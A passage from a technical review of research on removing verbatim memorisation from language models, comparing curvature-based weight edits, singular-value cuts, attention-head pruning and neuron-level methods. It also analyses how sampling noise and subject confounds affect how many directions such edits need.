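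In the 1B version of OLMo-2, the K-FAC edit reduced exact recall to 2.8% on Dolma and 27.7% on quotations, compared with 3.0% and 57.0% for BalancedSubnet. K-FAC had the lower perplexity at 7B, but at 1B it raised perplexity from 23.19 to 26.53, while BalancedSubnet raised it to 25.41. Even at 7B, BalancedSubnet changed the ranking of likely next tokens less, with a similarity to the unedited model of 0.97, compared with 0.91 for K-FAC.

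### The cost to arithmetic and facts

Deleting flat directions also reduced accuracy on arithmetic and factual recall. The edited 7B model retained 66–74% of its original accuracy on arithmetic-heavy tests and 74–86% on factual questions without a source text. It retained 93–99% when the source text was in the prompt, and 95–106% on logical reasoning.

BalancedSubnet did much less harm to arithmetic and factual recall than the K-FAC edit. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7% after the K-FAC edit but only to 61.0% after BalancedSubnet. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, it fell from 80.7% to 59.8% after the K-FAC edit and to 77.9% after BalancedSubnet. The K-FAC edit therefore suppressed more unseen quotations but also removed more knowledge and arithmetic ability, a loss that does not show up in the two edited models' similar perplexities.

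One GSM8K problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. The edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word and correctly arrived at 20, 80 and 160, but then gave their sum as 220 instead of 260. Such errors suggest that the edit damaged the model's ability to calculate more than its ability to plan a solution.

"Logical reasoning intact" is a fair summary, but results varied by task. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 81.2% at evaluating Boolean expressions. It fell from 62.4% to 39.6% at counting objects and from 70.8% to 62.4% at following navigation instructions. The average over all 27 tasks fell from 49.9% to 47.5%, slightly less than with BalancedSubnet.

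Among facts, accuracy fell most on the rarest relations, such as a company and its chief executive, where it dropped by 78%. On common relations, such as a country's largest city, it changed by a few points at most. This would be expected if curvature measures how widely a direction is used, since the method would then treat a rarely used fact much like a passage memorised word for word.

Merullo and colleagues leave open why arithmetic degrades so much. The model may have memorised many sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms used for nothing else, and either would produce flat directions.

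Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, work out a simple linear case in which useful information goes the same way. Their model has some informative features and d "barcode" features, which are pure noise but help it fit wrong labels in the training data. Each barcode feature has variance 1. With n training examples and r informative features, an informative feature blends into the noise if its variance is below

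1 + √(d/(n − r))

With d = 250 and n − r = 1,000, the threshold is 1.5, so deleting the weak directions removes any informative feature below 1.5 along with the barcode. Predictions are best with nothing deleted if few labels are wrong, but with a partial deletion if many are, because removing the noise then helps more than losing some weak features hurts.

*CrispEdit* (2026) uses flat directions to add knowledge rather than remove it, on the assumption that changes there disturb a model's existing abilities least. The losses in arithmetic when these directions are deleted suggest that some existing abilities do depend on them. However, a small change along a direction can be harmless even if deleting it would not be.

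### Cutting singular values instead

The SVD edit tests rank more directly than the K-FAC edit because it lowers the rank of the matrices. It removes the components of each matrix with the smallest singular values and needs no data. In the table of results, it did about as well as the K-FAC edit on the 7B model, although it changed only layer 21.

Merullo and colleagues give the edit's settings as "pruning ratios" of 0.5% for the up and down projections and 50% for the gate projection, but they don't state whether a ratio is the share deleted or the share kept. Each of the three matrices has 4,096 singular values. If the ratios are shares deleted, the edit removed about 20 directions each from up and down and 2,048 from gate, or nearly 2,100 in total. If they are shares kept, it removed about 10,200 of the 12,288 directions.

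"Pruning ratio" here seems to mean the share kept, although the term normally means the share deleted. Merullo and colleagues describe the SVD edit for image models by the share it kept, which was 5%. The size of the effect also supports this reading. Dropping the 20 weakest of 4,096 singular directions should change almost nothing, so it would be a strange setting for a search to select. Keeping only 20 would almost switch off the MLP block, which seems easier to reconcile with an 18% rise in perplexity from editing one layer in 32. If so, the obvious comparison is to switch off the block completely. If that suppressed just as much recitation, the choice of singular directions would hardly matter.

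On either reading, the edit removed thousands of directions, whereas the hidden-state corrections of Zhang and colleagues used fewer than five. Removing thousands of singular directions from layer 21 gave nearly the same result as removing millions of K-FAC pairs from layers 23 to 25. Exact recall may need many parts of the network to work together, and break when any of several parts is badly damaged. That would explain the similar results more simply than if both edits had happened to find the one place where the passages are stored.

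Another possibility is that the two methods delete similar kinds of direction. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a matrix's large singular values may line up with the directions in which its inputs vary most, which also influence the curvature, but they did not check this directly. According to *Beyond Variance* (2026), standard compression relies on the related idea that directions with little variation are unimportant. Where the results differ, the K-FAC edit, which uses curvature, does better. On the 1B model, it left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for the SVD edit.

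The same holds for an image transformer that Merullo and colleagues trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The model gave 81.6% of these images their random label before editing and 3.5% after either edit. After the K-FAC edit, it gave 66.5% of them their true label, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. After the SVD edit, it gave 58.9% their true label, and its accuracy on new images rose to 67.8%.

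Cutting singular values from a trained model was already an established technique. In 2023 Sharma, Ash and Misra proposed layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), which makes such cuts in chosen layers, and reported that it could improve a model's reasoning. They were not trying to suppress memorised text. Their result means that reasoning can survive a large cut in rank whatever the deleted directions were doing, so good logical reasoning after the edit does not show that those directions were specific to memory. Merullo and colleagues cite LASER for a known side effect of such cuts, text with missing function words or no coherent meaning, and saw two examples of it in their own SVD samples.

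Training also affects how sharply memorised examples separate from the rest. Yunis and colleagues observed in 2024 that stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gave networks a lower effective rank, and they connected this with generalisation and memorisation. Merullo and colleagues trained additional image transformers on partly random labels with different amounts of weight decay. As weight decay increased, memorised and ordinary images tended to separate more sharply along the curvature spectrum. The separation was much weaker along the singular values. The number of directions an edit must delete may therefore vary between models of the same size.

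### Overlapping memories and smaller edits

Bernstein and colleagues repeated the curvature edit on small networks, where they could calculate each layer's Fisher matrix exactly instead of relying on K-FAC. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only about the top 45 directions in the first layer, the classifier retained nearly all of its accuracy on photographs but gave the memorised label for less than 30% of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more directions, so no cutoff could remove the memorised labels without also reducing accuracy on photographs.

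In a second classifier, where 10% of the photographs had wrong labels, the result depended on which images were used to measure curvature. Editing the whole network with curvature measured only on correctly labelled images suppressed the wrong labels selectively. Including the mislabelled images removed this separation, except in some individual layers. This suggests that, for language models, the text used to estimate curvature could matter as much as ρ.

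They also tested a small transformer that had learned to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt, and had then begun to memorise its training problems. Keeping only the most curved directions of one MLP block made the model worse on those problems but better on new ones, and recovered about half of the ability it had lost by training too long. The same edit to an attention block only made the model worse. This fits Merullo and colleagues' decision to edit MLP matrices, but a small transformer solving regression problems is very different from a large language model reciting text.

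In an experiment that bears directly on dimension, they deleted the nine weight directions to which the classifier's output on a single noise image was most sensitive. Accuracy across all the noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. Deleting the nine directions found from an ordinary photograph lowered accuracy on new photographs only from 84.3% to 83.1%. After they deleted the nine found from a mislabelled photograph, the classifier still gave the wrong label it had learned for 99.8% of the mislabelled photographs. So the memories of noise images overlapped a good deal, while those of mislabelled photographs hardly overlapped, perhaps because noise images look more alike than photographs do. Memorised passages of text might be like either. For instance, licence notices and web-page templates could share directions, while quotations from different books might not.

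Much smaller edits to the weights can also stop recall. Eichin and colleagues ranked individual weights in Pythia models by how much each helped lower the loss on memorised sequences in simulated training updates. In Pythia-1B, setting the top 0.002% (about 20,000 weights) to zero ended exact recall of every sequence in their sample. The loss on text the model had not memorised rose by less than 0.1, a perplexity increase of at most about 10%. But they tested the edit on the same 64 sequences they had used to choose the weights, so the result does not show that the edit would suppress other memorised text.

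Editing a small number of weights can still change many directions. If the 20,000 weights are scattered across a matrix, zeroing them can be an edit of very high rank, just as a diagonal matrix with 1,000 nonzero entries has rank 1,000. But Eichin and colleagues also found that in models with up to a billion parameters, they could end recall by editing a single attention head. In Pythia-1B, a head can write to the hidden state along at most 256 directions. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) also reports that pruning redundant attention heads suppresses recitation. The weights Eichin and colleagues identified were mostly in lower layers, whereas Merullo and colleagues edited only MLP blocks in the upper part of a different model. It is unclear whether attention heads would be an equally good target in OLMo-2 7B.

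An edit that targets one passage can have a rank of five or less. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each change affects one hidden unit of an MLP block. The unit still responds to the same inputs, but the vector it adds to the hidden state gives less support to a chosen token of the passage. The method makes at most five of these rank-one changes, at the tokens where the smallest change is expected to give the most suppression. After the edit, 24.45% of 634 passages could still be recovered from OLMo-7B in at least one of 21 attempts. An attempt counted as a recovery if it produced 20 tokens close to the original. REVS, an older method, left 32.02% of the passages recoverable and needed about 75 times as many changes.

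Hakimi and colleagues restored the original weights before moving on to each new passage in this test, so a rank of five describes what it takes to disrupt one passage. Editing a thousand passages at once could take up to 5,000 changes. The disruption was also at a few tokens, and the rest of the passage could still be in the weights.

The weights that Merullo and colleagues deleted are not well described as low-dimensional. The SVD edit removed at least 2,000 directions from a single layer, and the K-FAC edit removed millions of pairs, which in general do not fit into a small subspace. Recall itself could still depend on far fewer directions than were deleted, because both methods remove everything below a cut-off, including the weights behind rare facts and arithmetic, and some of those directions are probably irrelevant to recitation. To estimate how many matter, one could restore the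 deleted directions a group at a time and check which groups bring back the memorised text. Recall would depend on a small part of the deleted set if a few groups brought back most of the passages, but would be spread across the set if each group brought back different ones.

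## Whether recall is separate from ordinary language modelling

Directions used for recall can be deleted without much harm to the model's other abilities only if ordinary text makes little use of them. Low rank doesn't guarantee this, as deleting part-of-speech directions from Pythia-6.9B showed. Even removing a direction along which activations vary little can harm the model if later layers depend on it.

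A gate relaxes this condition by applying the edit only to tokens where it detects recall. The deleted directions can then be as important to ordinary text as any others, provided the gate rarely opens on such text. Recall has to be detectable, but it doesn't need directions of its own. The weight edits described so far have no gate, so they affect every token.

Huang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that recall is so entangled with general ability that removing it without harm will be very difficult. Their evidence, like most later evidence, mainly concerns network components, such as attention heads and MLP blocks. The number of components involved in recall is weak evidence of how many directions are involved.

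### Components and directions

An attention block consists of several heads, each of which weights earlier positions separately. Pythia-2.8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. Each head writes to a subspace of at most 80 dimensions within the 2,560-dimensional hidden state, so an experiment that traces recall to one head has narrowed it to that subspace. A single hidden unit of an MLP block, often called a neuron, writes along only one direction.

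Recall can also be spread over every component and still be one-dimensional. Suppose that all 1,024 heads and all 32 MLP blocks contribute equally to a recall signal along one direction u. Removing any single head would weaken the signal by about 0.1%, so someone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that recall has no particular location. Projecting u out of the hidden state after the last layer, however, would remove the whole signal.

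### Training the same model with and without a passage

Huang and colleagues started from partly trained Pythia models and continued training them twice on the same data. In one run, they replaced some of the data at regular intervals with passages newer than Pythia's training corpus. The other run, without those passages, produced a control model. They also made versions of the passages with the tokens in random order.

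Better language models memorised more. Later checkpoints memorised longer stretches than earlier ones after the same number of exposures, and passages were usually memorised better in their natural order than shuffled. After a single exposure in a batch of 128 sequences, Pythia-6.9B could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of a natural passage and 5 of a shuffled one.

Some apparent recall is ordinary prediction. The control model correctly predicted about a quarter of 2,000 tokens that a 160-million-parameter model recited. The sample included shuffled passages, which the control model could hardly have predicted, so the share is probably higher in natural text. A model could still produce such tokens after an edit that removed everything it had learned from the passage.

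For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues copied internal states from the model that had memorised the passages into the control model while both processed the same prompt. Copying the last layer's hidden states made the control model produce the right next token 85% of the time. But no copy from a single layer made it recite more than one or two tokens, and at four tokens the success rate was close to zero. They take this as evidence that the memory is distributed across tokens. The result is weak evidence about dimension, because the control model had to process each new token with its own weights, which did not store the passage. It would have failed to continue the passage even if recall in the other model depended on a single direction.

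A variant of this experiment tested whether recall uses the same weights as ordinary prediction. The researchers copied either the input or the output of a block into the control model. If copying the input works as well as copying the output, the control model's own weights can perform that block's part in recall. Suppose the control model gives the right token 10% of the time when neither is copied, 30% with the input and 40% with the output. Its weights then reproduce (30 − 10)/(40 − 10), or two thirds, of the block's effect. In the real models, this share was above 50% in most layers, for both attention and MLP blocks. It was only about 30% in the MLP blocks of layers 1 and 3 and the attention blocks of layers 1 and 4, which probably hold more of what the model learned from the passages.

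However, memorised and ordinary text could share weights without sharing directions, because a weight matrix acts on every direction of its input. Memorised passages might produce a component along some direction where ordinary text has almost none, and the control model's matrix could process that component in much the same way. The measured share would then be high, yet deleting the direction would barely affect the modelling of ordinary text.

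Huang and colleagues also trained models with some of the weights frozen. With the attention heads frozen, a model could still reproduce 40 tokens on average, about 80% of what it reproduced when all weights could change. This happened only when a passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples. At one in 50,000, models memorised nothing if only their MLP weights or only their attention weights could change. So MLP blocks can store passages while the attention heads do their usual work, but recall still depends on those heads because they carry the prompt to the MLP blocks. Removing heads could therefore stop recall without erasing the stored text.

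To find which part of a prompt triggers recall, they replaced the hidden state of one prompt token at one layer with a state from unrelated text, and checked which recited tokens changed. Some recited tokens stayed the same no matter which state was replaced. A closing bracket, for instance, depended on the opening bracket rather than on the start of the passage. This method can miss a cue carried by several tokens, since replacing one leaves the others in place. Later tokens can also depend on text the model has already recited, which may be why dependence on the prompt fell as the recitation went on.

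Prompts with different wording can trigger the same recall. Given the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, Pythia-6.9B continued with "perfectly normal, thank you very much" even when the prompt replaced "Dursley" with "Slytherin" and "number four" with "number twenty-one". It did not when the prompt used the name "Kingsley" or replaced "proud" with "glad". The cue in this example is evidently not a single word. Many prompts might lead to the same position along a few directions, but Huang and colleagues did not measure how many directions separate the prompts that work from those that fail.

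### The search for a responsible head or neuron

Other researchers had looked for the components responsible for recall in models that were already trained. In 2024 Stoehr, Gordon, Zhang and Lewis studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model trained on the Pile. According to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025), the study's main findings were that memorised paragraphs had larger gradients in the lower layers than other text did, and that one head in layer 1, which attends to rare tokens, was crucial to recall. A large gradient means that small changes to those weights strongly affect the loss, but it doesn't show how many directions are involved. The head can write along at most 64 of the model's 768 dimensions, so even if it were solely responsible, recall could need dozens of directions.

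Later work confirmed the importance of lower layers in Pythia, but upper layers matter too. Dentan and colleagues note that Stoehr and Huang emphasised early layers, while Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal emphasised late ones in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution* (2025). Menta and colleagues bypassed the attention block in one layer at a time and found that this reduced verbatim recall. In the upper layers of GPT-Neo 1.3B, it did little harm to reasoning. The findings are compatible if lower layers identify a passage and upper layers help to turn that into the next token, since disrupting either step would prevent recall. An attention block can write along all 2,048 directions of GPT-Neo 1.3B's hidden state, so bypassing one does not usefully limit how many dimensions recall might need.

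Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) tested whether such searches find the right neurons, using two benchmarks summarised in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025). In one, they planted text in known weights and checked whether a search found those weights. In the other, they removed the neurons a search had picked out and measured what the model could still recite. Methods derived from pruning, which learn what to switch off, did well, but removing the neurons that supported one sequence often damaged the recall of others.

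Huang and colleagues later used Chang's neuron-pruning code on GPT-Neo 125M. Switching off 0.1% of the neurons lowered accuracy on the targeted passages by 25 percentage points and on other memorised passages by 9. The model has 36,864 neurons, so the edit removed about 37 directions, or three per layer. This is one of the few component experiments that also involve a small number of directions. The damage to other passages suggests that memories share some of these directions, which would make it easier to suppress all of them at once but harder to remove only one. Huang and colleagues also found that altered prompts could bring back some of the suppressed text.

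Lasy and colleagues looked for the connections involved in recall instead of whole components. GPT-Neo 125M has about 32,500 connections, each carrying the output of one component to the input of another. The researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts, one that led to memorised text and one that didn't, and replaced the values on some connections with those from the other prompt. A set of connections is called a circuit if replacing the values on it has nearly the same effect as replacing them on every connection.

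They found a circuit of 141 connections for starting a recitation and one of only 14 for continuing it. The larger circuit could also stop a recitation that had already begun. Using it to replace the memorised signal lowered the model's accuracy on the next memorised token from 97% to about 13%. The smaller circuit did much worse on the test of how recitation starts, but it also worked on other kinds of text, lowering accuracy from 90.5% to 4.5% on a sample of web pages and from 77.6% to 10.2% on computer code. Inducing recall was much harder, and on code the smaller circuit raised accuracy only from about 10% to 13%.

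The 14-connection result is weaker than it looks, because the two prompts in that test differed only in their last word. One ended with "a Pakistani field", which the model continued with "hockey", and the other with "a Pakistani politician", which it continued with "who". Any set of connections that carries the last word to the output would pass this test, whether or not it is involved in memory. This would also explain why the circuit worked on code and web pages. Lasy and colleagues were sceptical of such a small circuit, and found that both circuits performed poorly when they replaced the signals with zeros or averages instead of signals from a matched prompt.

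The larger circuit is better evidence, because its matched prompts were different sentences that called for the same next token. Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact "trigger" controls when the model recites, while the text is stored throughout the model. This resembles the earlier example of one switch for a thousand memories, but the circuit doesn't show that the trigger is low-dimensional, because each connection carries a component's full output, which can span up to 64 directions for a head and 768 for an MLP block. Lasy and colleagues also note a conflict with Stoehr and colleagues, who found memorised passages harder to disrupt than other text, even when they targeted the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients.

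### Removing hundreds of attention heads

If recall used mostly parts of the network that ordinary text can do without, removing those parts should suppress it at no cost. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed heads chosen without reference to memorised text. They trained an on-off switch for each head to turn off as many as possible without raising perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103. They then counted how many sequences each model could still recite, and compared this with removing the same number of heads at random. The results for 32-token prompts and 32-token suffixes were:

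| | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed | 729 of 1,200 | 396 of 1,024 | 374 of 1,024 |
| Sequences recited before | 5,540 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| After removing chosen heads | 473 | 2,875 | 3,500 |
| After removing random heads | 330 | 4,326 | 4,751 |
| Perplexity before | 10.08 | 7.56 | 6.90 |
| After removing chosen heads | 9.16 | 7.32 | 6.73 |
| After removing random heads | 146.82 | 18.30 | 17.20 |

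Removing the chosen heads suppressed most of the recitation and slightly improved perplexity. On the face of it, this is strong evidence for separateness. But random removal suppressed nearly as much in the Pythia models, and more in GPT-2 XL. The choice of heads made a large difference to ordinary text and a small one to recall, so the results don't show that the chosen heads had any special role in memory. Recall may simply need most of the heads to work together. A randomly damaged model might also fail at recitation because it fails at nearly everything, which makes random removal a poor control for this question. (The random figures for GPT-2 XL are doubtful anyway, because the paper gives identical counts for removing 729 heads and 558.)

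A second set of switches, trained on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, gives a better comparison. In Pythia-2.8B these switches removed 249 heads and left 6,995 of the 20,000 sequences intact, while accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 74.9% to 75.4%. The two sets of heads differed, but neither was needed for the task its switches were trained on, and both mattered for recall. Recall is therefore unlikely to depend on one narrow group of heads.

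The loss in performance may be greater than these figures suggest. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro measured performance on a separate part of the benchmark they used to choose the heads, and a model tuned to Wikipedia could improve on that benchmark while losing other abilities. They did not test arithmetic or factual questions, where the K-FAC edit did most of its damage.

As with the K-FAC edit, exact matching exaggerates the loss of recall. In Pythia-2.8B, an error rate of about 6% per token would account for the whole drop. On memorised text, the model's first choice of token was on average (geometric mean) roughly 6,600 times as likely as its second before pruning, and about 37 times as likely afterwards. On other text, the ratio fell only from 7.5 to 6.4, so pruning affected memorised text more. However, the other text was not matched for predictability, so part of this difference could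 reflect how pruning affects any highly predictable text.

None of these edits is small enough to be called low-dimensional. The 396 heads removed from Pythia-2.8B can write along up to 31,680 directions in total, an average of 990 per layer. As with the SVD edit of OLMo-2, removing far fewer directions might have been enough. If many heads write part of the recall signal along a common direction, removing the heads one by one is an inefficient way to delete it.

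### Whether passages share directions in the weights

Gradients give more direct evidence on whether passages share directions. The gradient for a passage is the direction of change in the model's weights that raises the loss on that passage fastest, so training moves the weights roughly the opposite way. Learning one passage helps the model learn another if their gradients point the same way, and has almost no immediate effect on the other if the gradients are at right angles.

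Eichin and colleagues measured this for saved checkpoints from Pythia's training. For each checkpoint they simulated one more update and split its effect on a passage's loss into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity) × (size of update) × cos(angle between them)

Sensitivity is the length of the passage's gradient, averaged along the path of the update. They call the cosine alignment. Memorised passages were more aligned with the updates they caused than text the model did not memorise. For passages with more than five copies in the training data, the cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for most of training, compared with about 0.25 for rarer memorised passages and 0.18 for text that was not memorised. The cosine is below 1 even for a passage's own update, partly because the optimiser rescales the step for each weight.

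Repeated passages also aligned with one another throughout training, whereas rare ones did so only for about the first 64 steps. Until about step 20,000, the alignment came largely from attention heads in the lower layers. So repeated passages seem to share directions, while rare ones mostly don't. Eichin and colleagues found that repeated passages clash with other training data, which suggests that ordinary text uses some of the same directions. If so, suppressing the text that is easiest to suppress as a group may also do the most harm to the model's handling of ordinary text. Rare passages are probably harder to suppress as a group, but suppressing them should do less harm. Other training data hardly seems to disturb them, though an average cosine near zero could also come from positive and negative effects that cancel out. The clash weakened in larger models, which suggests that recall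 interferes less with other learning as models grow.

A shared direction does not make the whole set low-dimensional. Suppose that N gradients have the same length and that every pair has cosine c. The share of their total squared length that lies along their common direction is

share = c + (1 − c)/N

and the rest is spread evenly over N − 1 other directions. For 1,000 passages with c = 0.3, the common direction accounts for 30% of the total, but capturing 90% takes 858 directions. Deleting the common direction might still disrupt every passage, if recall depends on it, and would leave most of what is specific to each one.

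These directions also differ from those in a rank-k intervention because they lie in the space of all the model's weights, so a step along one can change every matrix in every layer. For instance, adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to a 2,048 × 2,048 weight matrix is a step along a single direction in weight space, but the change has rank 2,048. Gradient alignment therefore shows that passages share changes to the weights, but not that those changes have low rank.

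The alignment in the lower attention layers led Eichin and colleagues to remove heads there one at a time. In Pythia-1B, most heads made little difference, but removing the first head of the first layer left only 6 of 64 memorised sequences extractable. Only one of those six was a rare passage, so rare passages also needed the head, even though their gradients did not stay aligned. Removing it also raised the loss on text the model had not memorised by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity, so the head is not devoted to memory. It may do something that recall depends on particularly heavily, such as passing on information about the previous tokens.

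In models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, the same search found no single head with this effect. Eichin and colleagues suspect that larger models have several copies of the mechanism, and the strongest alignment between passages does move to higher layers. They tested only the heads in three layers of each model, so they could have missed one elsewhere. But if several heads have the same function, their outputs may well lie along similar directions. That would explain how a very low-rank correction to the hidden state could suppress recall in Pythia-6.9B when removing any one head might not.

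## What each added direction gains and costs

How many directions an edit should use depends on how much each added direction reduces recall and how much it harms performance on ordinary text. The reduction in recall is easy to calculate if the spectrum is known, but the harm is harder to work out because it can have several unrelated causes.

### Diminishing gains

Let R measure recall, for example as the average log-probability of the correct tokens in the memorised passages. A small linear edit changes each hidden state from h to h − Δh, where Δ is a d × d matrix, and lowers R by approximately

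gain = Σ GᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ

Here Gᵢⱼ is the rate at which R falls as the entry Δᵢⱼ grows. The SVD of G splits it into rank-one pieces, and each singular value is the rate at which R falls when the edit uses that piece alone. The same calculation works for a change to a weight matrix.

Suppose that the singular values of G are 10, 6, 4 and forty 1s. Give the edit a fixed total size of 1, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and allow it at most K directions. The best edit then uses the top K pieces, each in proportion to its singular value, and its gain is

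gain(K) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_K²)

| Rank | Gain | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 72% |
| 2 | 11.7 | 84% |
| 3 | 12.3 | 89% |
| 13 | 12.7 | 92% |
| 43 | 13.9 | 100% |

The first three directions give 89% of the maximum gain, and the other forty add the remaining 11%. A lower-rank edit can match the gain of all 43 directions if it is larger, by 12% at rank three or 39% at rank one. Near a minimum of the loss, harm grows roughly with the square of an edit's size, so these larger edits would do 26% and 92% more harm, respectively.

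This curve flattens so quickly only because the total size is fixed. A projection removes every chosen direction at full strength, so its size grows as √K. With equal strength in each direction, the gains add up to 10 at rank one, 16 at rank two, 20 at rank three and 60 at rank 43, so the first three directions provide only a third of the gain at rank 43. A sweep over ranks can therefore show strong or weak diminishing returns on the same model, depending on how the experimenter sets the strength.

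If an edit's size is fixed and it does the same harm in every direction, allowing another direction cannot make the best edit worse. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that corrections with fewer than five directions did less harm than those with more. Unless the corrections with more directions were also larger in size, some of the added directions must have been spurious.

### Directions created by sampling noise

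An editor has to estimate the directions of recall from a limited sample of hidden states, and chance patterns in the sample distort the estimate. The spiked covariance model, a standard model in statistics, shows how large the error can be. It assumes that hidden states have variance 1 in every direction except one, u, where recall adds an excess variance ℓ. The estimate û is the direction in which n independent samples vary most. When d and n are both large, its squared overlap with the true direction is

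(u·û)² ≈ (1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ), where γ = d/n

provided that ℓ² is larger than γ. Otherwise the overlap is close to zero.

For d = 2,560 and ℓ = 2, the squared overlap between the estimated direction and u is 0.16 with 1,000 samples and 0.95 with 40,000. With fewer than 640 samples, the estimate is no better than a random direction. Deleting a direction with a squared overlap of 0.16 leaves 84% of the recall signal along u and mostly removes an arbitrary mixture of other directions.

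The 40,000 hidden states from a thousand 40-token suffixes are not independent samples, because tokens from the same passage share a subject and much of their context. In the worst case, the effective sample size would be only 1,000. If it were 5,000, the overlap would be 0.69.

Weak directions need far more data than strong ones. Suppose that each direction in the example spectrum has an excess variance proportional to its squared singular value, and that the strongest has an excess of 2:

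| Singular value | Excess variance | Samples needed to beat chance | Squared overlap with 40,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 640 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 4,900 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 25,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 6.4 million | 0 |

With 40,000 independent samples, an editor would find that two directions worked well, a third helped a little, and the rest were noise. The best rank would be two or three, even though recall in this model uses 43 directions. A low best rank can therefore reflect the amount of data rather than the structure of memory. One way to check is to refit the edit with several times as many passages and see whether the best rank rises.

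Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so the formula applies only after whitening, which itself relies on an estimate. Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, prove a bound that doesn't need this assumption. If no vector is longer than M, then with probability 1 − δ the estimated covariance matrix differs from the true one by at most

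M² · [ √(2L/N) + 4L/(3N) ], where L = log(2d/δ)

and N is the number of independent samples. The top r directions span a stable subspace if the gap between the r-th eigenvalue and the next is clearly larger than this error.

The bound is too loose to use for choosing a rank. In the spiked example, M² is at least 2,562, the average squared length of a hidden state. At 95% confidence and 40,000 samples, the bound allows an error of more than 60, while the gap between the eigenvalues is 2. The bound therefore guarantees nothing, even though the estimate has an overlap of 0.95. The condition on the gap is still informative, because a cut between two directions of equal strength, such as two of the forty 1s, is arbitrary regardless of the number of samples.

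### Directions that carry subject or format

Lists of memorised sequences often contain many software licences and a lot of web-page boilerplate. A direction that separates such a list from ordinary text may therefore represent legal language or page layout instead of recall.

Suppose that recall shifts the hidden state by 1 along u, and that being a licence shifts it by 3 along another direction t, at right angles to u. If 40% of the memorised sequences are licences and the ordinary text contains none, the difference between the two averages is

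u + 0.4 × 3t = u + 1.2t

About 59% of this direction's squared length comes from the licences, so deleting it would disrupt how the model processes licences whether or not it had memorised them. A larger sample would only measure the same mixture more precisely. Changing the ordinary text used for comparison would fix the problem. If 40% of that text also consists of licences that the model does not recite, the t terms cancel and only u remains.

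A test on held-out memorised text can easily miss this confound. If the held-out sequences come from the same list, they contain the same share of licences, so disrupting the licences counts as success. A fairer test would use another kind of text, as Merullo and colleagues did with historical quotations.

The same problem arises in machine unlearning, which means editing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data. In one test, Xiao and colleagues wanted to remove knowledge that could help with biological or computer attacks. They looked for directions that were strong in technical texts on these subjects and weak in Wikipedia articles, but such directions could represent technical writing in general. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the same kind of material with harmless academic texts as well as general ones. This should better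 protect related knowledge, although texts on the same subject can still differ in style.

### Directions that general ability also uses

Some directions contribute to both the recall of memorised text and the processing of ordinary text. A larger sample or a better comparison will not exclude them from the estimate, because they do contribute to recall. Whether to remove them depends on whether suppressing recall is worth the harm to the model's performance on ordinary text.

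Let cᵢ be the curvature of the loss on ordinary text along piece i of the edit. If the total harm is fixed instead of the total size, and the pieces do not interact, the best gain becomes

gain = √(σ₁²/c₁ + σ₂²/c₂ + …)

In the example spectrum, suppose that the direction with singular value 6, the second largest, has a curvature of 9 and all the others have a curvature of 1. Its contribution falls from 36 to 4, while the direction with singular value 4 still contributes 16. The best rank-two edit therefore skips the second direction in favour of the one with singular value 4, and gains 10.8. An edit that ranks directions by recall alone would take the two largest singular values, including the more harmful direction, and gain 10.2.

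ReGLU, the method of Xiao and colleagues, uses a related rule. For each direction q, it compares the average squared component of the text to forget, F(q), with that of the text to retain, K(q):

value(q) = (1 − β)F(q) − βK(q)

The parameter β sets how much caution to apply. Suppose one direction has F = 8 and K = 2, and another has F = 10 and K = 20. At β = 0.3 their values are 5 and 1, so both are worth using. At β = 0.5 their values are 3 and −5, so only the first is worth using.

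Giving too much weight to the text the model should retain limits forgetting. Xiao and colleagues varied this weight, β, from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured accuracy on questions about computer attacks, which was 44.5% in the original model. Accuracy fell to 30.1% at β = 0.3, but only to 36.6% at 0.5 and 42.6% at 0.7. Forgetting was also weaker at β = 0.1, where the retained text had the least weight and accuracy was 38.2%.

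Wang and colleagues apply a strict cut-off instead of weighing gains against harm. Their edit may use only directions in which the retained text has an eigenvalue below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes more directions available but allows more disturbance of retained knowledge. They also point out that if the text to forget lies entirely in protected directions, no permitted edit can change it. In that case, the editor has to accept some harm or use a gate.

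A few checks can distinguish these causes. A direction that comes from sampling noise should disappear when the editor repeats the fit on other passages of the same kind. A direction that represents subject or format should persist in that check, but disappear when the ordinary text matches the memorised text in subject and format. A shared direction should survive both checks, and deleting it should reduce both recall and general ability.

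### False alarms from gates

A gate limits the damage from a spurious direction, but it also opens by mistake on some ordinary tokens. Suppose that each direction has its own gate, that each gate opens on 1% of ordinary tokens, and that the gates are independent. The share of ordinary tokens that at least one direction changes is then

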